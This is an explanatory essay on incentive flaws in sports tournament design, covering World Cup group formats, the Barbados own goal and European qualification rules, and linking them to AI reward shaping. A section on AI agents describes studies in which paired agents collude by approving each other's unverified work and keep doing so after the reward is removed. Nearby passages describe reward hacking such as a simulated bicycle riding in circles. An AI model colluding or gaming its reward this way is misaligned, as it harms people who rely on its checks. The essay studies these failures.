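The result alone is weak evidence either way. Chater and colleagues found that about a quarter of 192 World Cup group matches between 1998 and 2018 ended in draws, so two honest teams would often draw. The order of the goals is more informative, and it makes an agreement to draw seem very unlikely. If the teams had agreed on one, Mahrez had no reason to score so late, when Austria might not have had time to equalize. His goal also changed Algeria's next opponent from Switzerland to Spain.

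The incentive may still have affected parts of the match. Algeria looked content to run out the clock at 2–2, according to AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026). But a team might also slow down because it was tired or afraid of conceding. The model describes what a team should do if it cares only about advancing, but players may also want to win, enjoy attacking or worry about their reputation. Algeria's supporters had been waiting 44 years for some revenge for Gijón, as Skretta notes in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* (2026).

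One exciting match also doesn't show that the format is safe. Csató and Gyimesi report that Medina (2026), a simulation study with data from real matches, found that teams draw more often when a draw benefits them. *FIFA Does it Right* (2018) counts six matches at the 2018 World Cup that offered an opportunity for collusion, and three of them ended in a result that suited both teams. Six matches are too few to show much by themselves, but they fit Medina's finding.

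Chater and colleagues argue that a result that suits both teams damages their reputations even if they played to win. Iran would have had a grievance against the format however well the teams played, because its place depended on a match that neither side needed to win.

### Groups of three and the format that replaced them

FIFA's original plan, adopted in 2017, looked worse. The 48 teams would have played in 16 groups of three, with two teams advancing from each. One team in every group would have had to sit out the last match, as Algeria did in Gijón.

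Guyon worked out when this would make collusion possible. Call the team that plays the first two matches A. B and C then play the last match and can both advance at A's expense in any of these cases:

- A has a draw and a defeat.
- A has two draws.
- A has a win and a defeat, with a goal difference of zero or less.

For example, suppose A beats B 1–0 and loses 2–0 to C. If B then beats C 1–0, all three teams have three points, and C wins the group on goal difference (+1, against 0 for B and −1 for A) despite losing that match.

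To estimate how often this would happen, suppose first that the teams are equally strong and that each wins any match with probability $p$. A draw then has probability $1-2p$. Let $q$ be the probability that A's goal difference is zero or less, given that it has a win and a defeat. The probability that collusion is possible is

$$2p(1-2p) + (1-2p)^2 + 2p^2q,$$

with one term for each case. Guyon takes $p = 3/8$ and $q = 0.6$, which gives about 42% for one group. With 16 groups, an opportunity somewhere would be practically certain.

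Real groups are less equal, and the order of the matches then has a large effect on the risk of collusion. Guyon estimates this risk using plausible but invented probabilities for a strong, a middling and a weak team. It is about 15% per group if the strong team plays in the first two matches, because that team will usually have qualified by then, and around 50% if either of the other teams plays in both. Even with the better order, an average of 2.3 groups would have an opportunity for collusion, and the chance of at least one is over 90%. The better order is also unfair to the strong team, since only the team that finishes its matches first can be the victim.

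FIFA considered abolishing draws and deciding level matches by penalty shoot-out. Guyon calculates that this would reduce the 15% to about 10% and the 50% to about 33%. But a team that had already secured first place after 90 minutes could then eliminate A by deliberately losing the shoot-out, and would still finish first.

Chater and colleagues found lower rates for groups of three, between 2.7% and 8.2%, partly because they define collusion more narrowly. For example, if A has drawn with B and lost to C, then C has already qualified before the last match, between B and C. Guyon counts that match as a collusion risk because a draw would also take B through, while Chater and colleagues class it as a match with nothing at stake for one team.

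In March 2023 FIFA dropped the plan and chose 12 groups of four. FIFA's *Men’s and Women’s International Match Calendar (IMCs) approved* says the new format "mitigates the risk of collusion" and guarantees every team three matches. The change increased the tournament from 80 matches to 104, and WHYY's *FIFA expands 2026 World Cup again to create 104-game program* points out that this also gave FIFA 24 more to sell.

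Chater and colleagues had already examined the replacement format. The table shows the share of last-round matches in which they found an opportunity for collusion, depending on which teams play each other in that round.

| Format | Best schedule | Worst schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 32 teams, groups of four, two advance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 48 teams, groups of three, two advance | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 48 teams, groups of four, eight third-placed teams also advance | 2.8% | 9.5% |

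On these figures, the new format was no safer than the one FIFA had rejected. But the last row is a worst case, because it covers only the last group to finish, where the teams know exactly what a third-placed team needs to advance. Csató and Gyimesi object that this makes the format look worse than it is, because teams in earlier groups have to guess. Group J was the last group to finish in 2026, so the worst case was the relevant one for Iran.

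The best schedule for the old format is the worst for the new one. When only two teams advance, Chater and colleagues recommend that the strongest team play the weakest in the last round while the two middle teams play each other, usually for one remaining place. But if third place can also be enough, both middle teams may go through with a draw. Austria and Algeria, second and third behind Argentina, met in this situation. For the new format, Chater and colleagues therefore recommend that the two strongest teams play each other in the last round while the two weakest play for third place.

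Some researchers think that FIFA could have kept groups of three. According to Csató and Gyimesi, two changes proposed by Stronka (2024) would reduce the expected number of matches open to collusion from 5.5 to 0.26. A lottery weighted by goal difference would break ties, so teams could no longer be certain that a particular score would take both through. The order of the matches would also depend on earlier results. Troyano (2023) also leaves the order open in *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments*, and finds a risk comparable to that of the traditional groups of four. But Guyon considered a flexible order in which the loser of the first match plays in the second, and concluded that it does not reduce the risk when two teams advance.

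Guajardo and Krumer say in *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups* that collusion is still possible in the 48-team format, and they propose alternatives. Csató and Gyimesi report that Medina's simulations suggest the number of uncompetitive matches in the last round nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, mainly because of the third-placed qualifiers and the head-to-head tie-breaker. Teams in groups that finish later are more tempted to play for a result that takes them through. Medina would let only the top two teams in each group advance and send the best group winners straight to the round of 16. That would make winning a group more valuable and remove the link between third-placed teams in different groups.

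### When two sides can gain at a third's expense

All these cases depend on a simple condition. Let $V_A(r)$ and $V_B(r)$ be the prizes that two opponents can expect after result $r$. If

$$V_A(r) + V_B(r)$$

is the same for every result, then whatever one side gains, the other loses, and no result can be better for both. Collusion can pay only if the combined prize can rise. When the number of places is fixed, it can rise only if somebody else loses a place.

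In a knockout match, only one team advances, so the two teams can't help each other reach the next round. In Gijón, a narrow German win sent both teams through, whereas a draw or an Austrian win would have sent only one. In Kansas City, both teams would advance with a draw, but only one would if either side won.

We can calculate the gain in Kansas City by assuming that the teams were equal and that an honest match would have ended in a draw a quarter of the time. Each team would then advance with probability 0.625, so together they would take 1.25 places on average, and Iran would advance with probability 0.75. An agreed draw guarantees both teams a place, so their combined gain is 0.75 of a place, and Iran loses the same amount.

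Collusion requires a larger combined prize, but each side must also get something out of it. Guyon considers a format with groups of three in which only the winner advances. Suppose A has beaten B and drawn with C. B is already out, and C can overtake A by beating B. If B lets C win, the combined prize of B and C rises from nothing to one place, but C gets all of it. B has no reason to help unless C pays, though B also has little reason to try hard. Theorists who study tournaments with a single champion measure what a pair could gain by fixing their match with a similar sum, the chance that either of them wins the tournament.

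An organiser can also keep the combined number of places the same and give each team something else to play for. Guyon suggests ranking all the group winners and runners-up by their results, so that the best teams get the weakest opponents in the knockout stage. A team already sure of advancing would then still have a reason to attack. But teams would not know where or when they would play next until the last group had finished, and teams in the last group would have an advantage, as they would if teams chose their opponents.

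### AI agents that check each other's work

The combined-prize condition can also hold for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. If a developer has two agents check each other's work and rewards them for approving it, both may get more reward by approving everything. Any errors they let through then harm the person who relies on the checks.

*PROVE* (2026) describes a simple version. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both agents complete a task and then check the other's work. They must reject it unless they have read the complete log of how it was done. But a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so they can never read a complete one. An agent that follows the rule therefore rejects correct work, and then learns that its verdict was wrong. The same thing happens the next time it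 follows the rule.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what happens after agents in such a setting start to collude, which here means accepting work they have not verified. The rule was again impossible to satisfy, and the reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono saved 45 histories of pairs that had begun colluding and restarted them under different conditions, totalling 1,325 runs with three models.

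The comparison with football has limits. Austria and Algeria could both have tried to win without breaking any rule, and one of them would have advanced, whereas the agents had no honest way to do well. An agent may also gain by accepting whatever its partner does, in which case the two are exploiting the same faulty reward without really needing each other. Accepting correct work without reading the log does no immediate harm, but an agent that does this would also accept faulty work.

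Cahyono's most surprising results came from changing the incentive or the partner. In one set of runs, Cahyono replaced one of the colluding agents with a newcomer and removed the reward for accepting work. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the reward stayed, collusion resumed, even if the newcomer was a different model.

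A football team that expects to gain from a draw today has no reason to want one next week if the table is different. Cahyono mentions that simpler pricing programs, which learn by trial and error, also stop colluding when they get a new rival. The language models kept colluding without the incentive, so the incentive alone cannot explain their collusion. Their memory of earlier episodes seems to have been responsible, since erasing all of it ended the collusion in every history, while erasing only part often did not.

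Cahyono also tried repairing the channel between the agents so that they could follow the rule. Agents that had been colluding then immediately rejected deliberately faulty work as reliably as new agents did, without a monitor having to catch them first.

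## Barbados v Grenada 1994: a bonus that made an own goal worth scoring

A badly chosen bonus can distort how a team plays even when it isn't colluding with its opponent. On 27 January 1994, in a Caribbean Cup qualifying match, the Barbados football team deliberately scored an own goal because it needed to beat Grenada by a larger margin.

Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico played a round-robin, and only the group winner went on to the finals in Trinidad and Tobago. The organisers wanted every match to have a winner. If the scores were level after 90 minutes, the teams played up to 30 minutes of extra time, and the first goal ended the match. That goal counted double, so the team that scored it won by two.

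Puerto Rico beat Barbados 1–0 and then lost to Grenada in extra time. RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, a page in an archive of football statistics, confirms that the doubled goals counted in the group tables. Grenada's single goal therefore gave it a goal difference of +2:

| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

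Barbados had to win by two, because a one-goal win would leave it with a goal difference of 0 and Grenada with +1. The bonus was already partly responsible for this. If Grenada's earlier goal had counted once instead of twice, a one-goal win for Barbados would have left all three teams level on points and goal difference.

Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada got a goal back. A Barbadian defender scored it as an own goal, apparently by accident, according to Simon Gardiner's book *Sports Law*, as quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without scoring a third goal. Then, in the 87th minute, two Barbadian players, Sealy and Stoute, passed the ball between them, and Sealy shot it into his own net.

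That made it 2–2. If the score stayed level for three more minutes, Barbados would have another half-hour in which one goal was enough.

### The last minutes in numbers

We can check Sealy's decision with some invented probabilities. Suppose that in any minute of ordinary play Barbados has a 2% chance of scoring and Grenada has a 1% chance. Barbados's chance of scoring first in extra time is then

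$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (1 - 0.97^{30}) \approx 0.40.$$

If nobody scored in extra time, the match would go to a penalty shoot-out. RSSSF's table for another group suggests that a shoot-out win counted as only a one-goal win, so Barbados would probably have gone out even if it had won on penalties.

After the own goal, Grenada could qualify by scoring in either goal. A 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat would be enough, since Barbados needed to win by two. Suppose having two targets raises Grenada's chance of scoring to 5% a minute. With three minutes left, Barbados's chance of qualifying is $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.06$ if it keeps attacking and $0.95^3 \times 0.40 \approx 0.34$ if it scores an own goal.

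| Score (Barbados first) | Time left | Barbados's best action | Grenada's best action | Barbados's chance of qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 8 minutes | Protect the lead | Score | 0.95 |
| 2–1 | 7 minutes | Attack, with an own goal in reserve | Prevent a goal at either end | 0.39 |
| 2–1 | 3 minutes | Score an own goal | Prevent a goal at either end | 0.34 |
| 2–2 | 3 minutes | Defend both goals | Score at either end | 0.34 |
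| 2–2 | 30 minutes of extra time | Score | Score, or hold out for penalties | 0.40 |

These figures ignore unlikely sequences such as two quick goals, but the case for the own goal doesn't depend much on the details. With three minutes left, the own goal was the better move if Barbados had more than about a 7% chance of scoring first in extra time.

Barbados was also right not to score the own goal straight away. With seven minutes left, an immediate own goal would have given it a 0.28 chance of qualifying, against 0.39 if it attacked for four minutes first. Each minute of attacking might have brought a third goal, and it left Grenada less time to respond to an own goal. In this simple model, waiting until the last minute would be best, but a real team might not have the ball then.

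The rule also gave Grenada good reason not to score in the few minutes before the own goal. Grenada was losing 2–1 but would go through with that result, whereas an equaliser would have sent the match to extra time and put its place at risk.

The Grenadians realised too late what was happening and started to attack their own goal. Sealy had expected this and was standing next to their goalkeeper. The Barbadians defended both goals until the 90 minutes were up. Thorne scored the winner four minutes into extra time, for an official result of 4–2. Grenada's coach, James Clarkson, said he felt cheated and that his players "did not even know which direction to attack".

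### Why FIFA did not punish Barbados

FIFA took no action because, according to Kendall and Lenten, Barbados had been trying to get the best outcome it could under the rules. Csató agrees with the decision because the own goal did not harm a third team. Puerto Rico, the other team in the group, could no longer win it. Csató calls the match perhaps the most famous example of a design that leaves a team strictly better off for performing worse, although Barbados, like the badminton pairs, only improved its chances.

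FIFA was much harsher on Indonesia's Mursyid Effendi for his own goal in 1998, but Effendi wanted to lose the match and Sealy was trying to win. Sealy would therefore not clearly have broken a rule like the one in badminton's code, which requires players to use their best efforts to win a match.

A more specific rule might have prevented the own goal. In basketball, a basket that a player deliberately scores against their own team does not count. Csató describes how this rule affected a match at the 2014 Asian Games, in which a Philippine player shot at his own basket against Kazakhstan, hoping to force overtime and win by more. A similar rule would have worked in Barbados, because only Grenada could then have scored the equaliser, and Grenada had no wish to, even into an open goal.

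The basketball case also shows that a team can have a reason to force overtime even when no score counts extra. Basketball overtime doesn't end with the first basket, so it gives a team more time to build a lead. In the Barbados match, the first goal in extra time ended the game, so counting it once would have limited the winning margin to one goal and removed the reason for the own goal.

The organisers dropped the rule after the tournament. It had decided five qualifying matches and backfired this badly in only one of them. Kendall and Lenten think somebody should have worked through scenarios or run simulations beforehand, starting with close matches that decide who advances.

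### Bonuses that speed up learning

AI developers also add bonuses, usually because a model would succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for success alone, as in the game NetHack. Adding smaller rewards along the way is called reward shaping.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes one of the first well-known failures. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a model for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The model rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back. In another early example, a soccer robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and touch it as often as possible.

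Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their theorem uses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number. (A state is a situation the learner can be in, such as a position on a map.) The designer might choose higher numbers for states closer to the goal. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

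$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The theorem is that a policy is best with this bonus exactly when it is best without it.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)].$$

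The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and after $T$ steps only its two ends are left:

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the learner did. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonus changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016) gives a different proof in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

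Suppose there are three states, A, B and a goal. The learner starts at A and can move to B, and from B it can move to the goal or back to A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, no other move gives a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving back and forth between A and B is worth 0.

First, the designer adds a flat bonus of 3 for each move from A to B. Going straight to the goal is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But the learner does best if, like the bicycle, it never reaches the goal. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 3 on every second step, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8.

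Now the designer uses potentials of 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for the goal:

| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |
| B to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The learner still gets an immediate reward for moving from A to B, which helps before it has ever reached the goal, but it loses that bonus when it leaves B.

| Policy | No bonus | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
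|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Move between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | −2 |

Both totals in the last column are exactly 2 lower than with no bonus, and 2 is the potential of the starting state.

The theorem holds for any potential function, but some are more helpful than others. The ideal potential for each state is the expected total reward from following the best policy from there, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Klassen describes a rough estimate for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward for the remaining steps.

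Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy score best. A different bonus may still work in one environment, as the flat bonus would in the example if the learner could not move back from B to A, but it is not guaranteed to work in others.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses this problem for reward functions that language models write. A bonus on every step can reward the learner for delaying the end of the task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that, but it can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

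### Testing the doubled goal

The doubled goal in the Caribbean Cup was a one-time bonus, since a match could have only one. It fails the theorem's test because a potential-based bonus would add the same total from a given position however the match ended. From 2–1 with three minutes left, the doubled goal adds nothing if the match ends 2–1, but adds one goal if Barbados forces extra time and scores.

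The potentials cancel along every sequence of states, no matter which side caused each move, so the rule is still flawed in a two-sided match, even though the theorem was written for a single learner.

Suppose the bonus had been potential-based, with $\gamma = 1$ because football has no discounting. To pay a team one extra goal when extra time ends, the organiser would have had to give extra time a potential of −1 and every other state a potential of 0. The team would then have lost a goal on entering extra time and got it back at the end, whether or not it had scored. Barbados would have had no reason to score an own goal, but neither team would have had any extra reason to attack in extra time.

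That would have been useless to the organisers, who, according to Kendall and Lenten, introduced the rule to encourage teams to win close matches. A developer may only want a model to learn faster, and a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can be enough for that. Footballers already know how to play, so an organiser who adds a bonus usually wants to change what they do. The theorem rules out such bonuses, and an organiser who wants one has to check by other means that it changes only the intended behaviour.

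### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, even if that reward was wrong. In the boat race described earlier, the original reward was the game's score, and circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing. No potential-based bonus could have fixed that, because it would have changed the totals for circling and finishing by the same amount. For the same reason, a reward function that is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition remains hackable after such a bonus.

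Shaping has become attractive for language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often receive a score only at the end. Developers can also use one AI model to supply the potentials for another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that can interpret images, and notes that the guarantee holds even if that model's judgements are wrong. Bad judgements may slow training, but in theory they do not change which policy is best.

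In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model rates each state from 0 to 1, but if more than about 1% of its ratings are out of range or malformed, the bonus no longer strictly has the required form. The paper also warns that two well-known systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, let a language model write rewards of any form, so a bad output can change which policy is best. It recommends that developers either use potentials or explain why they need something more general.

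Changing the potentials during training poses another difficulty. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives potentials from a model of response length, recommends keeping that model fixed because the standard guarantee no longer directly applies if the model changes along with the policy. But *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when potentials change.

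The telescoping sum suggests how both can be right. The terms cancel if the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state equals the potential added when it entered. Suppose the learner in the three-state example enters B when B's potential is 5, and an update then raises it to 6. If the bonus subtracts 6 when the learner leaves, the terms no longer cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* likewise stresses that the result for changing potentials requires a specific structure and does not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. According to *Reward-Zero* (2026), many modern bonuses, such as those for exploring unfamiliar states, change during training or depend on what a model has learned, which can break the theorem's assumptions and bias the policy.

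The training method can also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools and adds a potential-based bonus, with $\gamma = 1$, for the change in an estimate of how well the model would do. But the estimate is approximate, and the training method, GRPO, compares a group of responses to the same task and rescales their rewards. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to argue that the design is sound and does not claim a guarantee for the whole training process.

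The condition that final states have a potential of zero is easy to overlook. If a polished wrong answer ends with a potential of 0.8 and a clumsy right one with 0.2, then without discounting the wrong answer keeps a bonus 0.6 larger. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a rating of the model's reasoning as the potential. Because GRPO scores whole responses, the bonuses add up to the rating of the final response, and the paper presents this as leaving the best policy unchanged. That seems to conflict with the zero condition, since two correct responses with different ratings earn different totals.

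Rewarding better reasoning more may be a good idea, but it changes the objective. If the final potential were zero, the total bonus would be the same for every response to a given prompt. GRPO compares those responses only with one another, so a bonus on whole responses that met this condition would have no effect on training.

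## European football qualification: sound competitions that combine into an unsound one

The doubled goal in the Caribbean Cup was a bad rule within one competition. A team can also have a reason to lose when two well-designed competitions offer places at the same event.

In most European countries, football clubs play in a league, which is a round-robin, and a national cup, which is a knockout. Success in either can qualify a club for the following season's competitions run by UEFA, European football's governing body. The Champions League is the most prestigious and lucrative of these, and the Europa League comes second. Strong clubs tend to do well in both domestic competitions, so the cup winner has often earned a place through the league as well. It can use only one place, so the organiser needs a rule for reallocating the other.

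### Lokomotiv v Spartak, 2012

*Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) describes a case in the Russian league where that rule could have rewarded a defeat. The top two teams in the league qualified for the Champions League. The teams in third to fifth and the cup winner qualified for the Europa League. If the cup winner finished in the top two, its Europa League place went to the losing cup finalist. If the cup winner finished third to fifth, the extra place went to the sixth-placed team in the league.

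In May 2012 each team had one league match left, and Dynamo Moscow and Rubin Kazan were about to play the cup final. Suppose Dynamo wins the cup and its last league match, and Rubin draws with CSKA Moscow. Dynamo and CSKA then have 74 points each, with Dynamo ahead because it has more wins. Spartak Moscow, with 72 points, and Lokomotiv Moscow, with 66, still have to play each other. Lokomotiv will finish sixth whatever the result.

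| Lokomotiv's result | Second in the league | Dynamo's place | Who gets the spare Europa League place | Lokomotiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Dynamo (74 points) | 2nd | Rubin, as losing cup finalist | Out |
| Draw | Dynamo (74 points) | 2nd | Rubin, as losing cup finalist | Out |
| Loss | Spartak (75 points) | 3rd | Lokomotiv, as sixth in the league | Qualifies |

A defeat for Lokomotiv would have lifted Spartak above Dynamo, and the spare place would then have gone to the league instead of the cup. Unlike the badminton pairs in London, Lokomotiv would have been certain to gain by losing. But Rubin won the cup, so the situation never arose.

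### Dagaev and Sonin's theorem

Dagaev and Sonin proved that the problem is much more general. Their main theorem covers several leagues with the same teams in each, unlike Pauly's theorem about separate groups. It makes these assumptions:

- There are at least two leagues, and each offers at least one place at the same event.
- There are at least four teams, and more teams than places.
- A place is the only prize, and a second place is worth nothing to a team that already has one.
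- Every league ranks one team above another if it has at least as many wins, and at least as many wins and draws together, and is strictly better on one of these counts.
- If a team earns two places, the spare one goes to the next team in one of the leagues.

Under these assumptions, there is always some set of results in which a team qualifies if it loses a match and misses out if it wins. No ranking method or rule for spare places can prevent this.

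The proof constructs such a set of results. In the simplest case, teams A, B, C and D play in two leagues, and the winner of each qualifies. If one team wins both, the runner-up in the first league gets the spare place. A has won the first league and B has finished second. In the second league, only the match between A and B remains:

| Team | Points before the match | If B wins | If B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
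| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

B cannot win this league. If B beats A, C wins the league, so there is no spare place and B does not qualify. If B loses, A wins both leagues and B gets the spare place.

The organiser could give the spare place to the runner-up in the second league instead, but then the same example works with the leagues swapped. The same problem arises with more places or more leagues. A team that has just missed a place in one league can gain by losing to a team that has already earned one there, because the winner then earns a second place through another league and leaves one spare. Leaving spare places empty would remove this incentive, but the event would be short of teams.

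Dagaev and Sonin compared four rules for a system with one league and one cup. They found that a team can never gain by losing a league match if every spare place goes to the next team in the league. Under this rule, the cup winner always qualifies along with a fixed number of the best other teams in the league, and losing can't improve a team's position among those other teams. In the Russian example, Dynamo and the five best other teams would have qualified, and Lokomotiv was one of those five whether or not it beat Spartak.

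The drawback is that a losing cup finalist can no longer qualify through the cup, a chance that most European countries used to give. Examining the league and the cup separately would not have revealed the fault, and developers who build a training reward from several graders may miss faults in the same way if they examine each grader separately.

### The Champions League from 2024/25

UEFA stopped using the faulty rule for Europa League entry after the 2014/15 season, but similar faults have appeared since. Csató and Ilyin (2025), in *Misaligned incentives in sports*, list one in Champions League entry from 2015/16 to 2017/18 and another in Champions League seeding from 2015/16 to 2023/24. They show that Champions League entry became incentive incompatible again in 2024/25.

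The cause is the new European performance spot. The two countries whose clubs did best in Europe the previous season each get an extra Champions League place, which goes to the highest-placed club that has not already qualified in the domestic league. The winners of the Champions League and the Europa League also qualify automatically. If one of them has also earned a place through its league, UEFA gives the spare place to a club that would otherwise have had to play in the qualifying rounds, usually from a smaller football country. UEFA awards the performance spots last, after filling these vacancies.

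In Germany, the top four clubs qualify for the Champions League through the domestic league. If a German club wins the Champions League and finishes fourth at home, the place reserved for the winner goes to a club abroad, and the performance spot goes to the fifth-placed German club. If the winner finishes fifth instead, it takes the winner's place, and the performance spot passes to the sixth-placed club. The sixth-placed club therefore wants the European champion to finish fifth rather than fourth.

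This nearly gave a team a reason to lose in May 2024. Borussia Dortmund had reached the Champions League final and was certain to finish fifth in the German league. Eintracht Frankfurt was certain to finish sixth, and its last match was against RB Leipzig. Csató and Ilyin change the score of one earlier match, so that Leipzig would have been fourth with 64 points before the last round and Dortmund fifth with 63. Frankfurt could then have made sure that Dortmund stayed fifth by losing to Leipzig, and would have qualified for the next Champions League if Dortmund won the final.

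The same rule affected England two years later. Aston Villa had won the Europa League and was fourth before the last day of the league season. The Premier League explained that the club in sixth, then Bournemouth, could get a Champions League place if Villa dropped to fifth. For that to happen, Villa had to lose at Manchester City and Liverpool had to beat Brentford. Bournemouth was playing Nottingham Forest, so it could not benefit from losing, but it might have had a reason to lose if its last match had been against Liverpool. SPORTbible reported that Villa won and Bournemouth went into the Europa League.

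UEFA has not changed the rule. Under the 2026/27 regulations, it still awards the performance spots after filling the vacancies. UEFA approved the regulations in March 2024 for all three seasons up to 2026/27. RFEF's *Modificaciones reglamentarias de las competiciones UEFA para la Temporada 2026/2027* (2026), a notice from the Spanish football federation, includes UEFA's list of the main amendments for the third season, and none of them affects how men's clubs qualify.

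Csató and Ilyin propose two repairs. The first is for UEFA to reverse the order and award the performance spots first. That would have removed Frankfurt's incentive, but a club from a smaller country might still gain by losing to a possible European champion, since it could then receive that club's spare place. For example, the Swiss club Young Boys was already out of the 2024/25 Champions League when it played Celtic, whose domestic league offered a direct place. The second repair is to give a European champion's spare place to the next club in its own league, as Dagaev and Sonin's result would suggest. This removes the incentive completely, but it gives more places to the countries that already have the most.

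### Comparing teams from different groups

National teams can also qualify by more than one route. In European qualifying for the 2018 World Cup, the nine group winners went straight to the tournament and the eight best runners-up went to play-offs. UEFA compared the runners-up ignoring their matches against the last-placed team in their group. Such a rule makes comparisons easier when groups differ in size, but it can give a team a reason to care who finishes last.

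In a hypothetical example from Csató's *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2020), Bulgaria does better by drawing with Luxembourg than by winning. Bulgaria has already beaten Luxembourg once and has won one match and lost one against Belarus.

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's points in the group | 18 | 16 |
| Last team in the group | Luxembourg | Belarus |
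| Bulgaria's points against that team | 6 | 3 |
| Points that count in the comparison | 12 | 13 |
| Place among the nine runners-up | 9th, out | 5th, into the play-offs |

Bulgaria finishes second in its group either way, but if it draws, Luxembourg overtakes Belarus and Bulgaria loses three points from the comparison instead of six. The example also requires Bulgaria to beat France 8–0 and Belarus to beat the Netherlands 7–0, so it was very unlikely. Csató identifies nine qualifying competitions with this kind of fault. An organiser can avoid it by counting every match, or by deciding before the competition which opponent's matches to leave out.

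*When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2020) describes a much more realistic case, the match between Greece and Iceland on 3 April in qualifying for the 2016 European under-17 championship. There were eight groups of four, and the winners and the seven best runners-up qualified. Again, the ranking of runners-up excluded each one's match against the last team in its group. Before the match, France had 6 points, Austria had 2, and Greece and Iceland had 1 each. Poland was the weakest runner-up in the other groups, with 1 point and a goal record of 1–2 in the matches that counted.

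If either Greece or Iceland won, the loser would finish last and the victory would not count, leaving the winner with 1 point and a goal record of 0–1. That was worse than Poland's record because Poland had scored more goals. But if they drew 2–2 and France beat Austria, Austria would finish last. Greece and Iceland would take second and third place, and the runner-up would have 1 point and a goal record of 2–3, enough to rank above Poland.

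A draw of at least 2–2 was therefore a weakly dominant strategy for both teams: it was never worse than another result and would sometimes be better. It could raise their combined prize from nothing to one place. The team with fewer yellow and red cards would get that place, and the organisers would draw lots if the teams were level on cards. After reaching 2–2, each side would therefore have wanted its opponents to get booked.

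Austria beat France 2–1, so neither team could have qualified anyway, and Greece beat Iceland 1–0. Csató suggests that the players may have known the score in the other match. For the 2020 championship, UEFA began counting all group matches in this comparison, which removed the problem.

### How often losing would pay

All these rules fail the strict test of incentive compatibility, so an organiser may want to know which faults are serious. Csató measured one in European qualifying for the 2022 World Cup. The ten group winners qualified, and the runners-up went to the play-offs. Two more play-off places were based on the Nations League, another UEFA competition. They went to its best group winners that had not finished in the top two of their World Cup qualifying groups. A team lower on the Nations League list would therefore want those above it to finish in the top two. For example, Albania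 could have had a reason to lose both its matches against Hungary.

Csató simulated the whole competition ten million times, including the draw for the groups. The strength of each team came from its Elo rating $E$. If team $i$ plays team $j$ at home, its win expectancy is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_i + 100 - E_j)/400}},$$

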